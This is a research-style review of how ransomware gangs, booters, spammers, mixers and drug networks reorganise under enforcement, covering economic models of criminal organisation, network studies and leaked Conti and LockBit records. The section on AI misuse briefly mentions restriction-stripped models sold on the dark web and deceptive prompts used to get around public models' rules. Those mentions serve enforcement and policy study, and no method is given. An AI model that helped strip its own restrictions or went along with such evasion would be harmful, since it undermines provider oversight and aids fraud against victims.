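# How illicit online operations reorganise under enforcement, and what that means for AI misuse

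## How illicit online operations are organised and how enforcement reaches them

Illicit online operations are groups, businesses and loose networks that make money over the internet by breaking the law or a platform's rules. Ransomware gangs lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Attack-for-hire websites, or booters, charge a fee to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Spammers advertise counterfeit goods, and others sell cheats for online games or bots that play them unattended. Police, platforms and game companies try to shut these operations down, but quite often an operation instead splits, hands work to partners, moves, takes a new name or merges with a rival. Criminal use of AI models raises the same problem because it also depends on a string of separate suppliers.

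How an operation reacts to pressure depends a good deal on how its members divided the work beforehand.

### What an operation needs

Early spammers had to do nearly everything themselves: send the email, build the web shop, stock the goods, take the payments and answer the customers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) compares this with a later case, in which a spammer sells copies of designer handbags through Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk from a specialist, who pays other specialists for internet addresses, phone numbers and people to solve the puzzles that keep bots out. Someone else hosts the shop. A separate business takes the order, charges the card, has a factory ship the bag and pays the spammer a cut.

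These separate suppliers and steps form a supply chain of misuse. The goods differ between schemes, but most schemes need the same seven functions, and each function is visible to different people.

| Function | What it involves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool making | Writing malware, cheats or bots | Security firms that collect samples; buyers |
| Infrastructure | Servers, domains, networks of hijacked computers | Hosting companies, domain registrars, network operators |
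| Access to victims | Stolen passwords, deceptive messages, adverts, fake accounts | Email, phone and social media companies |
| Carrying out the act | The break-in, the attack, the fraudulent sale | The victim and whoever defends the victim's systems |
| Payment | Card charges, cryptocurrency, conversion into cash | Banks, payment firms, currency exchanges |
| Customer support | Helping buyers, haggling with victims | Customers, undercover buyers, anyone who obtains the chat logs |
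| Recruitment | Finding and vetting partners | Forum members, some of whom are police or researchers |

Nobody in the right-hand column sees the whole chain, but a single supplier can serve many crimes. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), by the EU police agency Europol, describes one such supplier, a group of seven Latvians who ran some 1,200 devices holding 40,000 phone SIM cards and rented out the numbers. Customers used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts, for fraud, extortion and migrant smuggling, among other things. Police arrested the seven in October 2025.

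Much of this work is dull. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and read forum and chat archives, and found that their work was mostly system administration, bug-fixing and customer service. They argue that illicit trades have generally grown large only where someone built shared infrastructure and rented it out, so that customers needed no skill of their own. The tedium also wears out the people who keep the servers running, and some quit. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) argues that coding is a fairly marginal skill in this economy and that organising matters more, so AI tools for project management, finance or translation could help a criminal business more than tools that write code.

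### Four ways to divide the work

An integrated group can perform nearly every function itself. Europol calls this a closed group when the crime is ransomware, and gives Cl0p and Play as examples. Their members have probably worked together for years, write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves. This structure gives them more trust in one another, and because they buy little from outsiders, they seldom appear in other people's seized or leaked records. But every attack takes up the members' own time, which limits their scale, and an investigator who gets inside may find the whole operation in one place. Researchers know this form least well. Lusthaus, van Oss and Amann remark in *The Gozi group* that the glut of forum data has drawn attention to online trading and away from the groups that commit the crimes. They examine whether one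 malware group worked as a "firm" in the economist's sense.

In a franchise, an operator (the person or core team that runs the service) supplies the brand, the tools and the payment handling, and outside partners called affiliates carry out the crime on their own account. In ransomware-as-a-service, for example, affiliates break into organisations and extort them with the operator's software, in return for a share of the ransom. The operator usually also runs a leak site, a web page that names victims, mostly those who have not paid. A franchise can grow cheaply. The spam programmes that Thomas and colleagues describe signed up hundreds or thousands of affiliates. Many of these affiliates sold nothing, but the programmes lost little because they paid only commission. However, an affiliate who has invested no money can leave for a competitor at any time. An operator who admits strangers may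 also admit an informer, and the operator's servers accumulate records of everybody's crimes. LockBit, a ransomware franchise, suffered a breach in May 2025 that exposed its negotiations with victims. Some operators accept slower growth for more safety by choosing their recruits. Europol distinguishes these semi-closed programmes from public ones, which almost anyone can join.

A market of specialised suppliers has no central organiser. Each buyer assembles an operation from parts, which is cheap and quick, and the parts can be very good, but buyers have trouble trusting sellers. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines 491 discussion threads from a Russian-language forum about crypters, services that disguise malware from antivirus software. Experienced members reckoned that most sellers were swindlers or did poor work. Members reduce the risk with escrow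 (a third party holds the money until delivery), security deposits and guarantors. Some buyers give up on the market and advertise for a salaried developer at $5,000 to $15,000 a month, complaining that the public services are too slow, too unstable or too widely shared. A crackdown on suppliers may therefore push some of the work back into closed groups, where outsiders can't watch it.

A market is vulnerable because it depends on strangers. Every purchase leaves a trace with someone else, and enforcement can push up its price. The market may also have only a few people connecting its parts. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, sorted nine fraud communities on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages, from technical tools to money laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage. The 8.8% that posted in three or more wrote 48.4% of the content.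 Those accounts look like good targets for enforcement, although someone who posts about only one stage on Dread may well carry out the others elsewhere.

A system with no central server lacks the thing police would normally seize. The clearest example is a newer type of cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to make the money hard to follow. Cryptomixer was a conventional mixer that had handled over €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016. Police seized three of its servers in Switzerland in November 2025, along with more than €25 million. Newer mixers are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by thousands of computers. Europol finds them harder to police because they bypass the financial firms that check customers' identities. Users rely on the code, rather than an operator, to return their coins. But they still have to turn the coins into spendable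 money somewhere, and police may still be able to identify and find the people who wrote the program.

Real operations mix these forms. The GozNym network infected more than 41,000 computers to steal bank logins. It had one leader, but Riehle's *Malware Group Dismantled* lists hosting providers, money-moving networks, spammers, coders and technical support among its services.

### What enforcement does

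An enforcement point is a place in an illicit operation's supply chain where a company or an authority can refuse, remove or seize something the operation needs. How much this disrupts the operation depends on how much money, time and trust it needs to replace the missing part.

States have the strongest tools. An arrest removes a person from an operation, if police can identify the suspect and the suspect is in a country that will cooperate. Seizure removes servers, domains or money, and a takedown seizes or disables an operation's domains, servers or accounts. Sanctions freeze a named person's assets and restrict their travel, and the publicity may scare off partners. These tools can be slow. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues collected 29 interventions against ransomware groups up to March 2024. Twelve of them, including four of the five sanctions, came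 after the group had already stopped or changed its name.

Companies can act sooner and on less proof. A platform can ban accounts, which works mainly by making new ones more expensive. Google (2015) studied how criminals register accounts in bulk and raised the black-market price of its own accounts by 30–40%. Technical detection uses software to recognise and block malware, cheats or bots. Sellers keep changing their products in response, and the crypter sellers on the Russian forum sometimes update theirs every day or two. Payment refusal targets an operation's income. *Stress Testing the Booters* describes a large intervention with PayPal against booters, and Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used one booter's leaked database to study how its customers responded when they had fewer ways to pay. A company can also sue for damages or a court order to stop the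 activity, without waiting for a prosecutor.

Police use warnings to reach the people around an operation. In July 2025, when police from 19 countries moved against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that floods websites with traffic, they also told more than 1,000 of its supporters that they could be legally liable. Police can also use warnings to protect victims. During the action against the ransomware groups Phobos and 8Base, they alerted more than 400 companies to attacks that were under way or about to start.

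### Five outcomes, and why they are easy to confuse

Enforcement sometimes changes very little. NoName057(16) lost over 100 servers and its activity dipped, but according to Europol it soon recovered. Where enforcement does change something, there are five results to distinguish.

Exit means that the operation stops and its people do not return to the business. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from a group that has only gone quiet. Meurs and colleagues counted a ransomware group as stopped if it posted no new victims after the intervention. By that rule, of the 17 interventions against groups that were still active, the group stopped after 7, kept attacking after 8 and changed its name after 2. One of the groups counted as stopped was Hive, whose operators said they had sold their software to another group, Hunters International. Meurs and colleagues treat the two groups as separate,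 but a stricter definition might not count this as an exit.

When a group returns under a new name, the same people operate under a different brand. Europol expects the members of BlackBasta to do this. The ransomware group's leak sites went offline after someone leaked its internal chats.

Displacement is the movement of activity to another provider, place or method. Police closed Archetyp, a dark-web drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. Two large competitors soon shut themselves down. In July a new market, BlackOps, opened with 41,942 listings, and by the end of November it had 63,979. Europol interprets this as users migrating, which is likely, but listing counts alone cannot establish whether the sellers are the same people.

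A field has fragmented only if it has more separate operations and the largest hold a smaller share. Europol saw more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and calls the field fragmented. The number of brands alone doesn't establish that, particularly as the same operators and affiliates appear behind several of them. The top-ten share, the percentage of counted victims that the ten most active groups claim, is a better check.

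The reverse is renewed concentration, in which a few operations absorb the trade again. In October 2024, Angel Drainer, a service that rents out tools for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, took over its large rival Inferno Drainer. Several of these outcomes can follow a single raid in turn.

This is why a fall in one group's activity is not the same as a fall in harm. Suppose a ransomware brand attacks 100 organisations a month and closes after a takedown. If its affiliates carry on with 80 of those attacks under three other brands, the closed brand's count falls by 100 but total attacks fall by only 20. Harm could even rise if the new brands pick hospitals or demand larger ransoms. Leak sites can also mislead, because fewer names appear when more victims pay, so the criminals look less busy while earning more. Meurs and colleagues conclude that displacement was limited, but they followed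 groups, so their figures would not count an affiliate who quietly joined a rival as displacement. A better measure would compare total harm across all groups with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the intervention.

### The supply chain behind AI misuse

A developer trains an AI model. A host, often the same company, runs it on servers and sells access. An access reseller may sell that access on, through accounts or keys it has pooled with or without permission. Some of this supply is stolen AI access, the use of a model or server at a victim's expense. A tool seller builds the model into a product, which is a criminal AI service if the seller markets it for crime. The user comes next, and the victim last. Many misusers bypass resellers and tool sellers. Europol notes that the dark web remains a hub for language models with their restrictions removed, but that fraudsters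 also frequently rely on public models, using deceptive prompts to get around their rules. Sundriyal and colleagues found that generative AI was widespread in the communities on Dread that deal in hacking, stolen data and fraud methods, but rare in those for forged documents, bank fraud and laundering.

Enforcement depends heavily on where the model runs. A model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, set by training. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the file on its own servers and users send requests to it, so the provider can monitor use, refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it without the developer's involvement. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies. Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host, which can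 monitor and refuse them, but a banned customer can download the file and run it elsewhere. In that respect an open-weight model resembles the mixer with no server, though criminals who use one still need computing power, a way to reach victims and a way to collect money.

### The kinds of evidence

Economic models predict how criminals would respond to a given pressure, but the predictions are only as good as the assumptions about costs and trust. Leaked and seized records give the closest view of an operation, including its ledgers and conversations, but only for operations that happened to be hacked or raided. Before-and-after measurements come closest to testing enforcement, though they rarely have an untouched group for comparison and the samples are small. The ransomware study above had 17 usable interventions. Test purchases prove what a seller delivers, but only for sellers willing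 to deal with a stranger. Court cases provide evidence that a defendant could challenge, but only about people who were caught. Companies that report on misuse of their own services can see things nobody else can, but they choose what to publish. Forum archives are large and fairly easy to collect, but they only record what people say, and Thomas and colleagues warn that cautious criminals and self-contained groups stay off the forums.

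## Economic models and network studies of criminal groups under pressure

People who commit crimes together have to know something about one another. Knowing a partner's real name, or where he keeps the money, makes it easier to trust him and plan with him, but it also means that police who catch one of the two can find the other. Criminologists call this the trade-off between efficiency and security. A group that shares information freely works faster than one that shares little, but it can lose much more in one raid. Enforcement changes the risk of sharing, so a theory of this trade-off also helps explain how groups reorganise.

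### Secrets as hostages

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models the trade-off mathematically. Its 2006 working-paper version, which has the same title, gives the steps in full.

An authority first divides a fixed budget among the N members of an organisation, which sets the chance αᵢ that it detects member i in any period. The members see this division, and each then decides whether to give any of the others incriminating information about himself, such as his identity, his whereabouts or evidence of a crime.

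The members then play the same game repeatedly. In each round a member can cooperate, which costs him c and adds λ to everybody's income, including his own. Since c is larger than λ, a selfish member would rather let the others cooperate. But c is smaller than λN, so the group does best when everyone cooperates.

If Ann has told Bob her secret, Bob can impose a penalty k on her in any round, so she has more to lose by slacking. But if the police detect Bob, they also detect Ann and anyone whose secrets Ann knows. Each detected member loses an amount b.

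A member who slacks saves c − λ today. From the next round on he loses the λ that each of his m cooperating colleagues was adding to his income, and he also pays k if someone holds his secret. Let δ stand for how much he values a unit of income in the next round compared with one now. He will cooperate if

δ ≥ (c − λ) / (λm + k).

Suppose λ is 1, c is 3 and a member has four colleagues who are cooperating. If nobody holds his secret, the penalty k is zero, and he cooperates only if δ, his patience, is at least 0.5. If somebody holds it and can impose a penalty of 4, he cooperates if δ is at least 0.25. Sharing secrets therefore helps only when δ is between 0.25 and 0.5, because more patient members cooperate without it and less patient ones slack anyway.

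In the model, one confidant per member is enough. A second person who knows a member's secret can't punish that member any harder, but gives the police another route to them. When member j confides in member i, the extra risk is that police catch i in a period when they would otherwise have missed j, which has probability αᵢ(1 − αⱼ). So the best confidant is the member whom police are least likely to catch.

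### A worked example

Suppose a group has five members, each with a 10% chance of detection, and a detected member exposes everyone he can identify. If all five know one another, each is safe only if the police detect none of them, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The expected loss is 5 × 0.41, or about 2.05 members.

Now suppose one coordinator knows the other four members, but none of them can identify him or each other. He is lost with probability 0.10. Each of the others is lost if the police find either that member or the coordinator, which has probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The expected number of members lost is therefore 0.10 + 4 × 0.19 = 0.86. The figure is the same for two pairs and a loner, if the members of each pair can identify each other.

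| Who can identify whom | Expected loss, all five at 10% | Expected loss, one member at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anybody | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Everybody knows everybody | 2.05 | 1.79 |
| One coordinator knows the other four | 0.86 | 0.49 (he is the coordinator) |
| Two pairs and a loner | 0.86 | 0.72 (he is in a pair) |

The coordinator and the pairs tie because the number of members is odd. Baccara and Bar-Isaac assume an even number, which makes pairs the better structure. Six members can form three pairs, in which everyone has given a hostage, whereas a coordinator can discipline the other five but is not disciplined himself. Three pairs lose slightly more people on average (1.14 against 1.05), but in the model the sixth member's work is worth that extra risk whenever the other members' hostages were worth the risk they added. They therefore find that when everyone faces the same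 chance of detection, the best structure is always either pairs, which they call binary cells, or no sharing at all, rather than a hierarchy.

Unequal risks change this, as the right-hand column of the table shows. If one member's own risk falls to 2%, making him coordinator cuts the expected loss to 0.49, while putting him in a pair leaves it at 0.72. When risks are unequal enough, the best structure is a hierarchy in which the members in most danger confide in a hub of the one or two safest members. Members with middling risks may still form pairs of their own, so police who catch the hub can arrest the most exposed members but miss these pairs.

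### How the form of enforcement changes the choice

So far the police have been watching people through their phones, bank records and movements. They can also watch for criminal acts, such as drug sales, in which case a member's risk rises with how much crime he commits. This favours a boss who does nothing illegal himself. His inactivity keeps him from being noticed, so he can hold everybody's secrets at no extra risk.

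Baccara and Bar-Isaac compare two ways to organise a criminal group of four. Each active member adds 1 to the group's income and runs a 25% risk of detection, and each detection costs the group 2. After subtracting the cost of the added exposure, a hierarchy with an idle boss gains 3, while two pairs, with all four members active, gain only 0.5. Pairs do better only if each member's work is so valuable that the group would lose too much by keeping the boss idle.

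Police traditionally pursued mafias through their crimes, which favours hierarchical groups. This implies that mafias should become more decentralised as surveillance technology makes it cheaper to watch people directly. Baccara and Bar-Isaac admit that the evidence is thin. They point out that one Italian trial in the 1980s convicted 324 connected people and that such large trials have since become rarer, but this could reflect how judges choose to run cases.

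The advice for police is to spread the budget evenly if that makes every shared secret too dangerous, and otherwise to ignore one member completely and divide the budget among the rest. The others will then confide in the ignored member, who may slack because nobody holds his secrets in return. This makes the group less productive than a set of pairs. But the police would find it hard to stick to this plan, because once the group has formed around him, he is the person most worth investigating.

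Harsher sentences can also backfire. If criminals keep one another in line by threatening to tip off the police, longer sentences make that threat more frightening and therefore more effective.

An operator who lives in a country that won't extradite him resembles the member with the 2% risk. The model suggests that such a person should run the centre, learn a lot about his partners and tell them little about himself, which is one way to understand the position of ransomware operators. The comparison is imperfect because the model's coordinator keeps the secrets in his head, where they are as safe as he is, while an online operator keeps them on servers that police or hackers in another country may reach. A safe country therefore protects the operator much better than it protects his affiliates. If his own risk stays at 2% but there is a 10% chance that someone obtains his records, the expected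 loss rises to 0.78 members (0.02 + 4 × 0.19), which is worse than the 0.72 for pairs who keep no records.

### Rivals, informers and the size of the firm

Baccara and Bar-Isaac take the number of members as given and leave out competitors. Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, argue that the structure of a criminal business depends on how easily competitors can enter. Where a newcomer needs little equipment, few helpers and no special knowledge, competition erodes profits, and existing criminals want to form a cartel. They can enforce it with violence, but if every member can punish every other, a mistaken killing may start a war. The members therefore let one boss do the punishing, and the cartel becomes a hierarchical firm. The boss may then use his power to rob them. Where entry is hard, there is less competition to suppress, so this risk isn't worth taking and the group stays flat.

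The two cases are the Sicilian Mafia and the pirates of the Caribbean. Selling protection in Sicily took only a gun, or sometimes only fists, and the trade came to consist of more than 100 hierarchical firms whose bosses decided who could work in their territory. Piracy was harder to enter, and pirates made most decisions without a chain of command. The cases can illustrate the theory but can hardly test it, since Sicilian villages and pirate ships differed in many ways besides how hard it was to enter the trade.

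Peter Reuter's *Disorganized Crime* (1983) belongs to an older literature which holds that illegality itself keeps firms small. Manzi and Calderoni's *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* cites two main reasons from that literature: the risk of law enforcement and the difficulty of enforcing agreements. Every new employee of an illegal firm is a possible witness, and the firm can't sue customers who don't pay.

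Data on cigarette smuggling in Germany are consistent with this. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), a government digest of research, summarises a study of customs cases from the 1990s, focused on Berlin. Officers had seized fewer than 50,000 cigarettes in 97.9% of the cases. A single suspect was involved in 91.6%, and no case had more than 17. But customs officers probably catch street sellers more easily than wholesalers, so the figures may overstate how scattered the trade was.

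These accounts disagree most clearly about a trade that anyone can enter. Reuter's reasoning implies that it should fill up with small firms, while Leeson and Rogers's implies that somebody should try to turn it into a cartel. These predictions are closer than they look, because a hierarchy can be small. Most Sicilian families had 10 to 30 members, and the largest had 214, only 44 of whom were full "men of honour". The theories also differ about what a boss is for, which affects what should happen after a crackdown. If his job is to hold secrets safely, a group should drop him once the police can reach him. If his job is to keep competitors out, his arrest should bring in newcomers, and anything that makes entry harder should make a boss less necessary.

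*Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency* (Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, 2018) models two criminals who choose between an equal partnership and a boss-and-soldier arrangement, knowing that the law offers lighter sentences to those who testify. If the soldier can help convict his boss, a large sentence reduction is worthwhile, even though it lets partnerships multiply. If he knows little, a smaller reduction works better, because it eliminates partnerships, though it does less against bosses. Criminals who expect large reductions are also more willing to commit the crime. In both this model and Baccara and Bar-Isaac's, a boss is safest when his subordinates can't identify him.

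### What happened to two drug networks

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on drug traffickers, because police wiretaps record who talks to whom. They draw each suspect as a point and each working contact as a line, or tie. Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Centralisation measures how much the ties run through a few people.

In Montreal, police intercepted a drug-importing network's communications for two years and seized 11 of its shipments, but arrested nobody until the final phase. Morselli and Petit (2007) used the intercepts to reconstruct the network. As the losses mounted, it decentralised and the critical positions passed to different people. Because the police had not yet arrested anyone, these changes can't simply be the result of arrests. Morselli and Petit also suggest that this flexibility, usually considered a strength, may have contributed to the network's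 downfall.

The second case arose by accident, when two Italian anti-mafia offices were watching the same man, a trafficker who moved cocaine and hashish from Spain to Italy in his own company's lorries. In June 2009 one office had him arrested, apparently because of poor communication between the two, and the other kept listening to his associates for another year. In *Come at the king, you best not miss*, Berlusconi (2021) used the court documents to compare the network over 217 days before the arrest and two periods of 197 days after it.

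Before the arrest the network had 63 known members and 146 ties. In the next phase it had 68 members but only 110 ties. Density fell from 0.07 to 0.05 and centralisation from 0.36 to 0.24, and both recovered slightly in the last phase. Senior members dealt directly with many people before the arrest. They drew back for a while afterwards, and by the last phase messages tended to pass along chains of people. One trafficker, for instance, stopped speaking to some buyers directly and used an intermediary instead. Throughout, family ties predicted who worked with whom.

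The network's trade suffered more than its structure. It had organised ten consignments before the arrest, about one every three weeks. In the following 13 months it managed four, about one every 14 weeks. It had lost the lorries and a group of Romanian suppliers, and switched to smuggling by car.

The number of ties in the network fell by 36, but removing the arrested man, who had the most contacts, would alone have cut it by 26. Phone calls had also started to drop in May, a month before the arrest. Police seizures had been costing the group money all along, and some later dealings may have escaped the wiretaps. The safest reading is that the arrest hurt the business badly for several months and that the remaining members became more careful. The group stayed in business until July 2010, when police arrested most of its members.

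### What simulations add

A simulation can try many enforcement strategies on the same network, which no police force can do, but its results depend on the rules by which the simulated criminals recover. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* (da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) distinguishes robustness, which is how many people one must remove before a network breaks apart, from resilience, which is how the network rearranges itself afterwards. The paper's data, a single snapshot of police records, could only address robustness.

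Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) tried to model how a criminal network recovers from disruption. According to Public Safety Canada, they combined four years of Dutch police intelligence with arrest records from the same region to identify people involved in growing cannabis. They then simulated five strategies for disrupting the network. Two removed people with influential positions, two removed people with valuable skills, such as tampering with the electricity supply, and one removed people at random. After each attack, the network recovered by one of three rules. No strategy worked, and some left the network more efficient than before, probably because it had been badly organised and the attack forced its members to find better connections. Those connections also made the network more visible, so Duijn and colleagues recommend steady pressure over a long period, preferably on a network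 that is still young.

By contrast, the traffickers Berlusconi studied became more cautious rather than more efficient. She suspects that simulations make recruitment too easy. A simulated grower can recruit any suitable criminal in the region, but a real one wants somebody he trusts, often a relative.

Another Dutch simulation also contradicts Duijn and colleagues. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) uses police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 and identifies 20 patterns of roles, such as trader, driver and financier. In the model, each person weighs the gains from crime against the risks when deciding whether to take part and whom to work with. Some simulated arrests and some attempts to recruit informants left the network with fewer ties but more crime, a result van Elteren and colleagues call "criminal opacity amplification". Arresting the people who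 linked different parts of the network reduced crime at first, but the effect wore off. In the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the published study, *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), van Elteren says that well-meant strategies can make organised crime more resilient.

Police data set the shape of the starting network, but the arrests and the crime that followed were simulated. The version of the model that best matched the Dutch data also gave people's decisions a large random element, and crime moved both up and down after an intervention. The results therefore show that arrests could have this effect, but not how often they do.

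The most detailed simulation is Manzi and Calderoni's, published in 2026. They based it on court records, including 172 seized ledgers, about a Naples clan that sold cocaine. The simulated group starts with 44 members and runs for up to five years. Each month it decides whether to buy drugs, and each day it packages and sells them. It also pays wages and recruits replacements. Manzi and Calderoni compared "efficient" groups, which trade in larger quantities and recruit for skill, with "secure" ones, which trade less and recruit people they trust. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. In one experiment, police carried out a single large raid on every group after two years, arresting a random share of the members and seizing their drugs.

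| Share of members arrested in the raid | Efficient groups still active after five years | Secure groups still active |
|---|---|---|
| No large raid | about 85% | under 50% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

The cautious groups did worse in every case except the harshest raid, mainly because they earned less and had smaller reserves. About 97% of all collapses happened when a group could no longer cover its costs, rather than when it ran out of people.

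In a more realistic experiment, efficient groups attracted more raids, and these came earlier and were heavier. Secure groups then survived more often, except when each raid removed only 10% of the members. However, much of this advantage comes from Manzi and Calderoni's assumption about how much more attention an efficient group would attract, and they say that data offer only partial guidance on this. Among groups that were raided just once, the efficient ones still did better. When Manzi and Calderoni tested more extreme groups, the most secure nearly always collapsed, while only about 20% of the most efficient did, even under intensive enforcement. These results therefore don't establish that caution helps a group survive.

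The finding about timing looks more solid, since it held for every type of group. Early raids destroyed far more groups than late ones, and repeated raids did more damage when they came close together. Duijn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a very different model. But both models simulate a single network with no competitors. As Manzi and Calderoni point out, if a group collapses and a rival takes over its customers, the supply of drugs may hardly change.

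### Do these results carry over to online markets?

The Italian traffickers had trouble replacing a man who owned lorries and knew suppliers in Spain. An online operator who loses a server or a batch of fake accounts can buy more from a stranger, so recovery should be faster than in any of the drug cases, and arresting one supplier should matter less. Complaints about sellers on the Russian crypter forum suggest that trusted partners are harder to replace, and finding someone reliable to handle money may be about as slow online as it is in Calabria. The drug studies are therefore a fair guide to closed groups and jobs that depend on trust, but a poor guide to anything sold in quantity.

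Online markets also weaken the link between trust and exposure that Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model assumes. A security deposit with a forum is a hostage too, since its owner loses it if he cheats, but it needn't reveal who he is. If deposits could replace secrets entirely, the five members in the example could discipline one another and still face an expected loss of only 0.50. Pseudonyms also limit exposure, because a captured member may be able to give the police only a nickname. Baccara and Bar-Isaac expected the hierarchical part of an organisation to grow if exposure passed only imperfectly from one member to the next. This might help explain how online franchises can take in so many strangers. But a nickname is a weak hostage, and a deposit protects a partner only up to its value.

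Leeson and Rogers's argument applies less well online. Many online trades are cheap to enter, which by their reasoning gives criminals a strong motive to form a cartel. But a boss can't easily have a newcomer beaten up without knowing his name or country. He would need another way to shut people out, such as control of a forum or payment channel. Without one, the trade is more likely to consist of many small firms, as in Reuter's account.

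Direct evidence from online networks is scarce. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built a simulation from 16,847 purchases among 7,295 users of a dark-web drug market. Removing the best-connected users worked well if the attack was large. When the attack reached only a small part of the market, removing many poorly connected users or flooding the market with noise was more effective, and both deterred more buyers and potential sales. That fits a market in which strangers can replace one another, because doubt about whom to deal with threatens it more than the loss of any one trader. However, these users were buying finished drugs rather than assembling an operation from hired parts.

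da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, had real arrests to work with. Between 2014 and 2016 Brazil's Federal Police raided a dark-web forum that circulated child abuse material. Only 7.4% of the users shared relevant content, so the forum might seem to have had an obvious weak spot. Yet police would have had to target about 60% of this core to break up its connections completely, and the arrests they actually made did about as much damage to the network as removing people at random. Members of a forum can all read the same threads, so few of them are essential to keeping the others in touch. A forum of this kind is not a business, though, and a business can fail for lack of money while its members are still in contact.

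### Predictions to check

The models and network studies lead to several predictions about online operations, and in some places they compete.

1. Operators whom police can't reach should know much more about their affiliates than the affiliates know about them. If someone exposes an operator's records, affiliates should become warier of large franchises and move to smaller or more selective groups. If they simply join the next large franchise, income matters more to them than exposure.

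2. Where defenders look for suspicious activity rather than for particular people, as a game company does when it bans accounts that play like bots, organisers should keep out of the activity and leave it to workers or accounts they can afford to lose.

3. When entry becomes cheaper, the top-ten share should fall and more short-lived brands should appear, if Reuter is right. Leeson and Rogers's theory allows a few groups to keep their hold, but only if they have some means of punishing or excluding newcomers. A lasting rise in concentration without any such means would count against both.

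4. After a takedown, activity should drop and then recover at a speed that depends on what the operation lost. Rented servers should take days or weeks to replace, and a trusted partner or payment arrangement should take months.

5. Early and repeated action should do more lasting damage than one large raid on a mature group. A fair comparison would have to allow for the fact that many young groups fail without any help from the police.

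6. Survivors of a raid should have fewer direct contacts with one another if Berlusconi and van Elteren and colleagues are right, and more if Duijn and colleagues are. Chat logs from before and after a raid could settle this, provided that the survivors haven't just moved their conversations somewhere else.

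## What leaked and seized records show about ransomware franchises

Outsiders have obtained large parts of the internal records of three ransomware franchises. Someone published Conti's chats in 2022, police seized LockBit's systems in 2024, and some of The Gentlemen's chats appeared on criminal forums in May 2026. Conti resembled an office with a payroll, LockBit signed up nearly 200 affiliates, and The Gentlemen is a small crew centred on one administrator.

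### From recruitment to payout

An operator usually starts by advertising for affiliates on a Russian-language forum. Some operators vet applicants and others charge them. LockBit's lowest tier cost $777 in 2025, and *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to scout for recruits. A new affiliate gets a login to the panel, a private website that produces a separate copy of the ransomware for each victim. The affiliate then breaks into an organisation directly or buys access from a broker. If the victim responds, they negotiate in a chat. If the victim refuses to pay, the stolen data goes on the leak site.

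Victims pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin, whose public ledger lets researchers trace how the money is split. Castaño and colleagues followed 19 payment addresses from LockBit's negotiations. In 16 cases, 19–20% of the money went to an address in the operator's database and the rest presumably went to the affiliate. This matches the 20% cut that the security firm Trend Micro reports for LockBit before the 2024 seizure. In seven of the 11 cases that showed the most common payment pattern, the remaining money ended up in one of two addresses belonging to large cryptocurrency exchanges. Affiliates who work separately may therefore still move much of their money through the same few companies.

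### Conti's payroll

A leaker released more than 168,000 Conti messages in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes him as a Ukrainian security researcher, while *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) describes him as an apparent insider.

In one chat, a Conti manager called mango sent the group's leader a budget for the part of the business that mango ran. It covered 81 people at a combined $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Conti's recruiters used ordinary Russian job sites, and some recruits did not know what their employer did and wondered why it paid them in cryptocurrency.

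Conti also had affiliates. Gray and colleagues looked for ransoms that the recipients had immediately split between two wallets in an exact proportion. They found such splits at 17 of 32 known Conti addresses, and Conti most often kept 20%. Ryuk, an earlier brand that the same people largely wound down in March 2020, had most often kept 35%.

Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti and $31.2 million in expenses, mostly salaries. A 20% cut of those ransoms would have been about $15.6 million, only half of the expenses. Conti also had money left over from Ryuk, and it may have kept the whole ransom when its own employees carried out an attack, which would make it only partly a franchise. The traced income is incomplete. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracking company, put Conti's proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone.

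Most people in the Conti chats had few contacts. Cornell and colleagues count 450 user names, and the median user wrote to two others and heard from three. The five best-connected accounts in Gray and colleagues' analysis all belonged to managers. These managers resemble the hub in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, except that they kept their conversations on a server, where one leak exposed them all.

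The chats are an incomplete record of how Conti changed. One person may have used several names, and some conversations took place elsewhere. The logs contain nothing from 16 November 2020 to 29 January 2021, and according to Gray and colleagues, gaps in the logs coincide with disruption by law enforcement. This makes it harder to study how the group responded to enforcement, because the logs are missing when they would be most useful.

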